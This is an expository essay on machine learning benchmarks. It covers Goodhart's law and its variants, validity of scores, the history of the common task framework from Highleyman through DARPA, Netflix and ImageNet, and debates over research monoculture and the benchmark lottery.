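# Benchmarks as the measure of progress in machine learning, and what goes wrong when a fixed metric becomes the goal

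## What is a benchmark, and how can its score stop meaning what it says?

In machine learning, where programs learn tasks from examples, a benchmark is a shared task with fixed data and a fixed metric that researchers use to compare methods. The metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a score. Benchmarks exist for recognising objects in photographs, transcribing speech, forecasting the weather and answering exam questions, and a researcher with a new method normally has to show that it beats earlier methods on one of them. Critics say that this rewards narrow work and encourages gaming, and that a score can rise without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay looking for a scientific case for benchmarks, accepts all these criticisms but still credits competition on leaderboards with most of the field's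 progress.

### A digit classifier and its score

MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, is small enough to show all the parts of a benchmark. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes its usual version as having 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. Each image has a label, the digit the writer meant. A researcher builds a classifier, a program that takes in an image and outputs a digit from 0 to 9, and adjusts it by any method on the training images until its outputs mostly match the labels. The researcher then runs the classifier on the test set, the images kept out of training and used only for scoring. Without that separation the score would be worthless, because a program that simply stored the training images with their labels would get every one right and might fail on the next digit anyone wrote.

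The metric for MNIST is accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right, or equally the error rate, the share it gets wrong. A public ranking of submissions by their score is a leaderboard. Yann LeCun, one of the creators of MNIST, kept an informal one on his website, and these are five of its entries from February 1999:

| Method | Test error | Mistakes in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
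| Linear classifier (a weighted sum of the pixels for each digit) | 12.0% | 1,200 |
| Nearest neighbours (copies the labels of the most similar training images) | 5.0% | 500 |
| Two-layer neural network with 300 hidden units | 4.7% | 470 |
| LeNet-5, a larger network, trained with distorted extra images | 0.8% | 80 |
| Boosted LeNet-4, several networks combined | 0.7% | 70 |

The linear classifier can serve as a baseline, a simple or earlier method whose score a new method is compared with. Boosted LeNet-4 held the state of the art, the best published score on a benchmark at a given time, but was surpassed long ago. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) puts current methods at about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 mistakes, and researchers now treat MNIST as solved.

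Anyone can download the MNIST test labels, so researchers score their own models. In a contest, the organisers usually keep the test labels to themselves and score what the teams submit. When many teams work on one public data set in this way, researchers call the arrangement the common task framework.

### Goodhart's law

People build digit classifiers to read digits beyond those 10,000 images. Nobody can measure that goal directly, so the score serves as a proxy. Goodhart's law, as people now usually use the term, says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart's original claim was narrower. He wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control.

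Stated that way, the law doesn't explain why the measure fails, and the reasons differ enough to need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons, building on Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). The paper uses G for the true goal and M for the proxy, and considers someone who accepts only options with M above some threshold.

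The simplest failure is selection on noise, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional. Let the proxy M equal the goal G plus noise. An option with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also had lucky noise, so its G tends to be lower than its M. Height correlates with skill at basketball, yet a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best in the world, who may be much shorter. On a leaderboard, suppose 1,000 teams submit classifiers that all have a true error rate of exactly 1% and make mistakes independently. On 10,000 test images, each will make 100 mistakes on average, give or take about 10, and the luckiest will make only about 70. It would top the leaderboard with an error of 0.7% despite being no better than the rest. (Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same images, which shrinks the spread.) Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as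 unavoidable wherever the proxy is inexact. It is also the mildest failure, as Garrabrant notes in the earlier post, because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, even though that value is too high. A second proxy whose errors are independent of the first will correct the value, which is how a test set corrects a score on the training data.

In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. A wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit is a fair guide to storm damage on most days but a poor one in a hurricane. Something similar can happen with high benchmark scores. Cutting mistakes on MNIST from 1,200 to 70 very likely required a model that was better at reading digits. But the best models now miss only a few images, which *Datasets* describes as pathological, and a method that gets three more of them right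 may be no better at reading ordinary handwriting.

Causal failure occurs only when someone intervenes to change the score, whereas the previous two need only a choice among options. A teacher who changes the grades in the register raises M without affecting what the pupils have learned. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a less crude version, in which a teacher drills pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests then become somewhat less correlated, because the teacher has altered one of the things that linked them. Training a classifier on the test images risks causal failure. Garrabrant points out that picking the best of several finished classifiers by their test scores does not, because the choice doesn't change how any of them performs.

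In the adversarial variant, other people deliberately game the metric to serve their own aims. The usual example, which may be only a legend, is that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. A contestant can similarly game a leaderboard by submitting many slightly different sets of answers and inferring the hidden labels from how the score changes.

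These mechanisms often occur together, and not everyone accepts the grouping. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the blog post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the original law does not seem to be about selection on noise. The second objection seems historically correct, and Garrabrant himself names gaming as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's own version. Separating selection on noise from gaming is still useful when reading a leaderboard, because the winners' scores will be inflated even if nobody cheats.

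In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often the two disagree by a very large amount. Intuitively, if huge discrepancies are vanishingly rare, the options with extreme scores are still mostly good, but if huge discrepancies are fairly common, searching for an extreme score mostly turns up options whose scores are far from their real value.

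### Three questions about a score

People who argue about benchmarks often mean different things when they call a score misleading. It helps to ask separately whether the score would hold on fresh data of the same kind, whether the test measures the ability it is named after, and whether that ability is worth pursuing.

Take fresh data. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the score of a classifier f as its average error on the n test examples,

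R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, and ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over the whole population from which the test images came. R̂ is a good estimate of R on three conditions: the test data are independent of the model, each example is an independent draw from one and the same population, and there are enough of them. The independence is the fragile part. A researcher who tries a change, looks at the test score and keeps the change if the score went up has used the test set to build the model, even though no test image ever entered the training data. The name for this is adaptive overfitting: fitting the peculiarities of a test set by using its earlier scores to choose what to submit next. How much of it actually goes on is an empirical matter.

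"Of the same kind" also covers less than it seems to. American Census Bureau employees and high school students wrote the digits in MNIST. In the source data, the employees' digits were the training images and the students' digits were the test images. The creators of MNIST mixed the two groups, then scaled and centred every digit. If a classifier scores just as well on fresh data of this kind, that shows only that it can handle scaled, centred digits by similar writers.

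Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can lack it even when scores hold on new data, as in an old and probably invented story that *Datasets* retells. A classifier learned to tell photographs of Russian tanks from photographs of American ones with apparently high accuracy, but the Russian tanks had been photographed under cloud and the American ones in sunshine. It would have scored similarly well on new pictures taken in the same way, because it was distinguishing the weather rather than the tanks.

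The metric can be at fault as easily as the data. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that answers "healthy" every time is 99% accurate but finds no one who is ill. In *How to judge a competition*, a guide for organisers, Pavão (2023) recommends other metrics for such imbalanced data. One is balanced accuracy, which gives the sick and the healthy equal weight and would give this program a score of 50%. He also warns that because the metric produces "the value that everybody is trying to optimize", an unsuitable metric leads to unsuitable solutions.

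Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. On their view, it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid or invalid until someone has said what they want to conclude from it. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured performance of a set of models, together with some assumptions A, implies the inference I. The same score of 99.3% could be used to support "This network classifies MNIST digits well", which needs few assumptions, or "This network reads handwriting", which needs many more, about joined-up letters, bad scans and writers from other countries.

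A score can pass both of those checks and still be for a task that nobody needs done. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, recall a complaint by the researcher Kiri Wagstaff about two data sets used by generations of machine learning papers, one for identifying species of iris and one for classifying mushrooms. She wrote that all the work on better iris and mushroom classifiers seemed to have had no effect on botany or mycology. *Datasets* points out that most people who use the iris data have no interest in irises. They want to know whether a learning method works on real measurements, and almost any real measurements will do for that. This is a fair answer, but whoever gives it has to show that a method that does well on irises also does well on problems people care about.

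### When there is no answer key

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by numerical weights. Training sets those weights automatically, so nobody writes the rule the network uses to tell a 7 from a 1. Some interpretability methods mark the pixels that contributed most to one answer. Others look inside the network for recurring patterns of activity, or for a small group of components that does a job on its own. Like other machine learning researchers, people who propose such a method want to show that it beats earlier ones, and a benchmark is the obvious way to do it.

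It is hard to find something to score an explanation of a network's output against. Digit classification has ground truth, a known right answer to check outputs against, because a person can look at the image and see a 7. There is usually no such label for why the network answered 7. Researchers can read every weight and repeat every multiplication, but those calculations are what they want explained. They can also build a toy network whose workings they fixed in advance, so that the right explanation is known. It is a further assumption that a method that succeeds on the toy also succeeds on a large network trained in the ordinary way, and Freiesleben and Zezulka would classify that assumption under A.

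Interpretability scores are therefore proxies from the start. A common one is faithfulness, which measures how closely an explanation, or the part of the network it picks out, matches what the whole network does. Another is human judgement. Pavão, who calls interpretability hard to measure, describes a contest in which programs had to predict people's apparent personality from short videos and explain their predictions in writing. A panel of experts in psychology, recruitment and machine learning rated the explanations. Any of the four failures can affect such scores, and they are harder to detect here than in a benchmark like MNIST. Researchers who distrust an MNIST score can collect and label more digits to check it, but they have no set of correct explanations that would show when a panel has been convinced by a false one.

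## How did beating a benchmark come to count as progress?

Around 1960, several American laboratories were writing programs to read handwritten letters and digits, but each tested its program on its own samples, so nobody could say whose method was best. At Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, Bill Highleyman and his colleague Kamentsky built a scanner that recorded handwriting on punched cards. They had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, for a total of 1,800 characters. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis already outlined many principles of modern benchmarking.

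*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how the two men tested other people's methods on these cards. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters, but it recognised only 19.6% of those on Highleyman's cards. The gap shows how little a score meant when each laboratory supplied its own test, though it doesn't prove the first figure wrong, because the handwriting was different. Bledsoe then tried the method on the cards himself, training it on 40 of the writers and testing it on the other ten. This was probably the first documented split between training and test data.

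Other laboratories asked for copies, and in 1963 Highleyman offered to send the data to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. Researchers used it even though he called it "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary" and wrote that a formal standard ought to be better thought out.

### Glamour and deceit

Benchmarks went quiet in the 1970s, and it took a funding crisis in speech and translation research to bring them back. The linguist Mark Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, starts the story with John R. Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had overseen the first communications satellite. (Orr and Kang call Pierce the inventor of the transistor, which is wrong. He coined the word, as the statistician David Donoho notes in *50 Years of Data Science*, published in 2017.)

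In 1966 a National Academy of Sciences committee on machine translation, chaired by Pierce, politely recommended spending on realistic, short-range goals. Liberman says funders inferred the criticism it left unstated, and American money for machine translation dried up for more than 20 years. Pierce was ruder in a 1969 letter about speech recognition, writing that most people in the field behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" and that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor". Orr and Kang apply these remarks to AI researchers in general, but Pierce was writing about speech recognition.

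Pierce's insults rested on a complaint about method. He said the typical researcher spent a lot of time and money on an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody gained any definite knowledge from it. In his words, "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, started a speech understanding project in 1972 and cut it off after three years. According to Liberman, there was no American research funding for speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986.

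Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, designed a programme in the mid-1980s to meet Pierce's objections, though Liberman's blog post *Authors vs. Speakers* credits "Charles Wayne and others at DARPA". The programme's method, known as the common task framework, began with a detailed task definition and evaluation plan, which the organisers drew up in consultation with researchers and published. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body that did not compete, wrote and published the scoring software. Every team received the same training data and some test data to practise on. The organisers held back the final test data for periodic public evaluations, and when the results came out, each team had to explain its methods to DARPA and to its rivals.

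It gave the funder something Pierce had said was missing, a way to see whether the money had bought anything. An official who couldn't judge a speech recogniser's design could still check whether its error rate was lower than last year's. Teams could no longer pick the sentences, speakers or metric that suited their system, but they could all still overlook the same things. TIMIT, a set of recordings that came out of the programme, has 630 speakers reading ten sentences each. According to *Datasets*, 70% of them were men, 578 were white, and most worked for Texas Instruments.

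Sceptics who shared Pierce's view said "You can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure", and researchers compared the testing regime to being back in first grade. But the scoring was automatic and the software public, so a team could also score itself on the practice data whenever it liked. Liberman says that researchers who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. Some groups joined without DARPA money because they wanted to exchange methods and results with the others.

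Liberman compares two conferences to show how far the habit spread. At one in 1983, none of the 34 presentations used a published data set or a formal metric. At another in 2010, all 274 used both. The comparison is rough because the first meeting was on applied work and the second was general, but that difference can hardly explain a change from none to all. In his experience, error rates on a shared task fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off, and most of the progress comes from many small improvements. On some tasks, error rates level off early. For recorded telephone conversations, they were stuck at 20 to 30% of words around 2000.

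The framework also changed which methods people tried. Speech is ambiguous, and Liberman argues that when every program has to interpret the same recordings, the contest becomes "a sort of gambling game" that rewards statistical methods. These methods need a lot of data, which made shared data even more valuable. On this account, competition on benchmarks provided a measure of progress in machine learning and also helped to create the field as it now exists.

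DARPA probably adopted the framework for speech recognition. Liberman and *Datasets* both say so, and the funding for TIMIT dates from a 1986 speech programme. Donoho, who otherwise follows Liberman closely, says DARPA adopted it for machine translation, after a team at IBM had made progress with the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament.

### Digits, films and photographs

MNIST, a digit-recognition benchmark with no independent evaluator, shows how a benchmark can reduce a field's interest in a method. On LeCun's 1999 list of results, a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, had an error rate within a tenth of a percentage point of the best neural network's. Related methods took the lead for a while in the early 2000s. *Datasets* cites these close results as one reason interest in neural networks dwindled in the 1990s.

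The Netflix Prize made this kind of contest famous. In October 2006 Netflix, then a company that rented out DVDs, offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. It released about 100 million ratings and kept back roughly three million. It used half of the hidden ratings to score a running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner, so nobody could win merely by tuning a program to the leaderboard. Orr and Kang count some 40,000 teams, presumably including teams that signed up but submitted nothing. *Datasets* counts 5,169 teams that made a submission.

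A leaderboard could settle an argument among specialists about which method worked better. Matrix factorisation describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendations as early as 1998, but it wasn't clear that it beat the older approach of finding customers with similar tastes. It clearly beat that approach on the Netflix leaderboard, and it became a standard method.

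The winning entry was less useful. It combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. By the time a team reached the 10% target in 2009, Netflix had also started streaming. The contest had accurately measured progress in predicting how many stars people would give a film, but those predictions mattered less now that Netflix could see what people watched, paused and abandoned.

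ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changed the direction of the field. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest on a part of it with 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if none was right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, and reported an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best team. Their entry was also trained on ImageNet pictures from outside the contest, but a version without them still had an error rate of 16.4%.

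People who had doubted neural networks found this hard to dismiss. The winning error had fallen only about two points the year before, from about 28% in 2010 to about 26% in 2011. With 100,000 test photographs, chance could account for a few tenths of a point at most. The winners hadn't chosen the photographs, the categories or the metric, and they couldn't see the test labels. The result also suggested that AlexNet did better because it learned its own measurements from the pixels. Most of its rivals fed hand-designed measurements of each image into a simpler classifier. Researchers later checked ImageNet scores against new photographs, but the 2012 margin was persuasive without that check.

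Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, argues that designs other than neural networks, easier to explain and much cheaper to run, could have produced the same jump. He thinks that if someone had entered one, it would have received the investment and years of refinement instead. This is possible but hard to test, because a design that matches AlexNet with ten more years of hindsight may not be one that anyone could have built in 2012. Either way, he is right that one contest result redirected a field, and that it could only do so toward a method someone had entered.

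### Scores as currency

Under Wayne, a score helped to justify a research programme to its funders. After 2012, much more money followed the scores. According to Donoho, companies and later almost all researchers switched to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and the switch involved thousands of hires at very high salaries and billions of dollars spent on computing. The sociologists Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. Google hired Hinton. Such hiring shows that firms paid for expertise in the winning approach, but not that they ranked job candidates by their benchmark results.

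Companies openly use benchmark scores to promote new products. When Google introduced its Gemini models in 2023, the accompanying paper covered more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the state of the art on 30 of them. It highlighted a result above human level on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes chief executives reciting their company's MMLU score to shareholders. Orr and Kang see this as the same glamour that Pierce complained about, except that companies now use benchmark results to produce it. Wayne had introduced neutral scoring to keep glamour out, but those scores came from a government body that tested systems on hidden data, whereas a company announcing a product usually reports its own results.

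Orr and Kang argue more broadly that machine learning became a sport, meaning that people compete for recognition under standard rules and with a common objective. They study three historical cases and find that Highleyman's data created a community, DARPA's framework created standard practices, and the Netflix Prize created open competition, with leaderboard position becoming the definition of success. They worked from published accounts and chose the cases because each illustrates a stage in this progression. Their history plausibly explains how beating a benchmark came to count as progress, but we can't infer from three cases chosen this way how strongly scores influence what researchers do today.

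*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) provides a little direct evidence on that. It reports interviews with eight computer scientists about leaderboards for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Three worked on language processing, two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area. Five were doctoral students, one was a master's student and two were postdoctoral researchers. The interviewers recruited them through one Canadian computer science department and by word of mouth.

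All three language researchers said that peer reviewers expected them to compare their work with the state of the art (SOTA). One called it "a tradition that you have to compare your methods with highest SOTA". Reviewers had also asked one participant why a paper didn't use a larger model, which the participant's university could not have afforded to run. The researchers in the other fields reported no such pressure. Privacy papers, for instance, are judged on formal guarantees. Benchmark scores therefore seem to influence reviewers only in fields that already accept them as evidence, although with two or three people in each group, the interviews can only suggest this difference.

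The study's details support a weaker claim than its main finding, which is that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough guides. Its own tally counts only six who expressed both doubt and use, and only three who used a leaderboard to narrow down their choice of model. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues, and five had known little or nothing about these leaderboards before the study. Seven knew that companies can tune models to a fixed test, and all eight preferred leaderboards on which people vote for the better of two answers. The most common request, made by seven, was to show cost next to the scores. For most of this small group, then, leaderboards had little to do with choosing a tool, and they affected the language researchers mainly when they tried to publish.

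### The case for competitive testing

Defenders of benchmark contests think the contests are a large part of why machine learning moved so fast. In his 2017 essay, Donoho called the common task framework, combined with a focus on prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. He wrote that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that have applied the framework systematically. His 2023 article adds shared code and calls the combination frictionless reproducibility. Researchers publish their data, along with code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on a common task with a public leaderboard. Someone who hears of a new result can then run it, or a modified version, within minutes and see at once whether the modification helps.

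Donoho thinks shared data, shared code and contests are all necessary, and tries to show it by considering what happens when one is missing. Without a contest, researchers share data and code but have no common number to improve, so their efforts scatter. Without shared code, as in the Netflix Prize, rivals can't build directly on each other's programs. Without shared data, as in much medical research, outsiders can't check a result or try to beat it. He says progress is notably slower in each case. He also points out that contests took face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor to human-level performance over several decades, often with methods that had nothing to do with deep learning.

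Benjamin Recht (2025) makes much the same case in *Metascience of pull requests*. He writes that machine learning thrived on open data, code that others can re-run and competitive testing, which he considers powerful tools for reducing uncertainty. He complains that many people around the field would rather develop more statistical tests than find out why the practice works so well.

The best example of a contest win that also solved a scientific problem may come from biology. Since 1994 the organisers of a contest called CASP have asked teams to predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis built models that substantially outperformed all earlier methods on it, and in 2024 they shared a Nobel Prize for their work.

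It is harder to show that the argument explains the field's speed. Tasks with plentiful data and clear right answers are easy to turn into contests, and they are probably also the tasks on which learning programs do well, so contests and progress could go together even if contests contributed little. Computing power also grew over the same years, and Donoho puts the growth in the world's computing capacity since the smartphone era began at perhaps 10,000-fold. Liberman lists cheaper computing and the growth of digital text among his reasons for the success of language technology, and ranks the change in research culture as only "probably more important". Nobody has tested the argument by giving two similar fields the same data and computers but only one of them a leaderboard. Still, the accounts of Bledsoe's method and of matrix factorisation show in some detail how a shared test corrected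 or settled a claim, and growth in computing power can't explain those cases.

The defence also covers less of the field than it used to, because it depends on openness. Recht himself points out that even someone who adapts a language model with published weights can learn only so much, because they don't know what text the developers trained it on. Donoho attributes the field's speed to researchers re-running and building on each other's work. A company that publishes a score but keeps its data and code private is still competing, but its rivals can't do either.

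## Does competing on benchmarks narrow what researchers work on?

A contest is meant to concentrate effort. Defenders such as Donoho think many teams working to improve the same score can learn from each other quickly. Critics reply that too many people end up working on the same few problems with the same few methods. The best figures are about data sets, because counting the data sets researchers use is easier than measuring how varied their methods are.

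### How many data sets researchers share

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, counted the data sets that machine learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. They drew on Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers, data sets and scores maintained by volunteers and Facebook's AI researchers. They sorted the papers by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is favourable), and kept 133 tasks covering about 26,700 papers.

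For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If xᵢ is the number of times papers used data set i, n is the number of data sets and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

Koch and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly papers on a task use data sets, and multiplied it by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of data sets, to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use every data set equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. If papers used one data set 70 times and three others 10 times each, the coefficient would be 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020. Holding the size and age of each task constant, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

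In most tasks, researchers had created more data sets than they had borrowed from other tasks, but they used the borrowed ones more. The figures below are medians across tasks.

| Group of tasks | Share of use that went to borrowed data sets | Share of data sets created for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
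| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Image generation is an extreme case, with only 7.49% of papers testing on data made for image generation. In language processing, concentration rose more slowly than elsewhere, and under some versions of the statistical model it may not have risen at all. Koch and colleagues suggest this may be because language researchers have larger communities or cheaper data, but leave the question open.

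They also traced 43,140 uses of data sets to the institutions that had introduced the data sets. Twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses. That number would fall to seven if the count included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular sets of small photographs whose origin was missing from the publication database. Four of the eight leading face recognition data sets, with about a third of the use, were funded only by companies, the American military or the Chinese government.

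*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes AI research as a closed cycle in which the people who decide how to evaluate systems also build them and benefit when others adopt them. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* defends benchmarks but accepts that they give large technology companies a structural advantage. The counts are consistent with this account, but Koch and colleagues say they did not test whether these institutions steer what others study.

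They also give reasons why concentration can be healthy. Researchers have to work on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good and to agree on what it measures. Large data sets are expensive, and some need medical records or driving logs that few institutions have.

The Gini coefficient calls for some caution because it rises when people publish data sets that hardly anyone uses. If papers use two data sets 50 times each, the coefficient is 0. If ten more data sets appear and are each used once, it rises to 0.81, even though the original pair's share of use falls from 100% to 91%. Some of the measured rise could therefore come from a growing supply of data sets. Researchers can also test very different methods on the same data set, so concentration on a few data sets doesn't by itself show that methods have narrowed.

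### How accuracy could crowd out other aims

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that competing on benchmarks has narrowed the methods researchers work on. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, read archives, and analysed about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. They use "monoculture" to mean a field that has committed itself to one approach, in this case ever-larger deep learning models.

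They argue that most sciences judge work on several qualities, such as accuracy, simplicity, cost and how much a result explains, and do so slowly, through peer review, theory and citation. A benchmark puts one quality first, usually accuracy. Even so, methods stayed varied for a long time. In the 1990s and 2000s, there were supporters of decision trees, support vector machines, neural networks and Bayesian networks, which represent how some facts make others more or less probable. None of these methods was far ahead on accuracy, and reviewers and theorists still cared about other qualities. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave credit to methods that could learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots.

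Around 2012, researchers became able to improve accuracy by spending more on data and computing. Neural networks benefited more than other methods from large data sets and from graphics processors, chips designed for video games that do many simple calculations at once. AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, had nearly the same design as a network LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable weights instead of about 10,000. In the following years, a larger network with more training data usually scored better. The safest approach for a researcher who needed a state-of-the-art score to publish was therefore to start from the current best model and change it slightly.

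Large companies had the data and the computers for this, and they liked its predictability. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that with more data and computation "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement, while nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that the two trends reinforced each other. Large networks are so opaque that reviewers struggle to judge them by anything except their scores.

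The data only partly support the last step, that other research programmes faded. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while the number on each of the other methods stayed roughly flat. Koch and Peterson treat a flat number as a decline because the field as a whole was growing so fast. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats their conclusion that these methods rapidly faded away, but leaves out that qualification. The other methods' share of the field certainly fell, but that could have happened without many researchers abandoning them, if most of the growth came from new people who took up deep learning.

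### Did deep learning simply work better?

Researchers may have moved to deep learning simply because it gave better results, which would produce the same publication curves. Koch and Peterson agree that deep learning was more accurate, and they name data, computing power and company funding as causes alongside benchmarks. It remains disputed whether methods that are easier to explain, or that need less data, would have kept more researchers if papers had not had to win on accuracy.

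Benchmarks spread from the late 1980s, but methods stayed varied for some 25 years afterwards, so benchmarks alone do not produce a monoculture. The timing doesn't settle whether they contributed to the later narrowing. Koch and Peterson can argue that no method could clearly outperform the others until computers were fast enough. A simpler explanation is that researchers switched once one method was clearly better.

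Comparing fields that judge work differently is a better test. *From inference to prediction* (2026), a study of machine learning methods across the sciences, finds that logistic regression, a simple statistical method whose weights people can read, remains well established in medicine. The study attributes this to medicine's different way of validating results, which supports Koch and Peterson's argument. But it also finds that since 2015, work using deep learning and AI has grown faster than total scientific output in all four of its broad domains, while logistic and linear regression have stagnated or fallen behind. Leaderboards don't decide what gets published in most of those fields, so they can't fully explain the shift. Koch and Peterson argue that fields which adopt deep learning tend to adopt its style of evaluation too. If they are right, few unaffected fields remain for comparison.

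Benchmarks have also helped unfashionable methods win. In 1987 DARPA ran a speech recognition contest between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that theory-minded linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical method won narrowly, then decisively the next year against a larger field. Before 2012, mainstream researchers also widely regarded deep networks as impractical and theoretically inelegant, and they largely failed to anticipate the shift to deep learning, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025). Reviewers who gave more weight to elegance might have delayed the adoption of both methods.

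But scores have also led the field away from methods that later proved valuable. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, describe the move from neural networks to support vector machines around 2000 as "locally rational but ultimately misleading". They argue that a new approach has to compete with rivals that have had years of tuning. For example, neural networks for translation existed by 1997, but statistical systems led until computers, data and training methods had caught up. In both cases the neural method eventually won on benchmarks, so the harm was a delay. Losing a method permanently would do more harm, but nobody can identify such cases.

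Researchers disagree partly about what "better" should include. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht accepted a conference award with a speech that compared deep learning to alchemy, because practitioners understood so little about why it worked. (Recht has since defended competitive testing.) LeCun was furious, and replied that keeping to methods because theory explains them is like searching for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else. That is a good answer to anyone who would reject a more accurate method for lack of a theory, but it doesn't address Koch and Peterson, who accept that the methods are more accurate and ask what the field gave up for that accuracy.

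I put more weight on their account of incentives than on their claim about what those incentives displaced. The interviews give plausible reasons for a researcher or company to choose scaling, but a company might well prefer predictable gains even without a leaderboard.

### The benchmark lottery

Even among people who agree that accuracy matters most, the winner can depend on which tasks they average. Many benchmarks are suites of several tasks, and the leaderboard ranks models by their mean score. Suppose three language models have these scores:

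| Model | Sentiment | Topic | Question answering | Word meaning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 86 | 70 | 70 | 79 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 86 | 90 | 79 |

Model B tops the leaderboard but isn't the best at any single task. If the organisers had left out either sentiment or topic, model C would have won with a mean of 82. If they had left out either question answering or word meaning, model A would have won with the same mean. Researchers who copy the winner would therefore copy a different model depending on which tasks the organisers included, even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

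In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) checked how often this happens with real models. They took the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight tasks meant to test language understanding, and recalculated the ranking for different subsets of tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks for which they list separate rankings.

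They found similar disagreement in a suite of 19 image tasks. They ranked 32 models on each task and compared each ranking with the overall one using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation averaged about 0.60, which means that a task's ranking and the overall ranking agreed on roughly 80% of pairs of models on average, ignoring ties. On some tasks the correlation was negative.

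These numbers show that the top model in a suite can easily change with the choice of tasks, but they exaggerate how much the overall ranking changes. A count of different rankings treats a swap between two nearly tied models the same as a complete reversal, and with 55 strong models there are probably many near ties. Of the 55, 49 never came first in any of those 70 subsets. Most of the models were variants of the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a very different kind of method would have won on other tasks.

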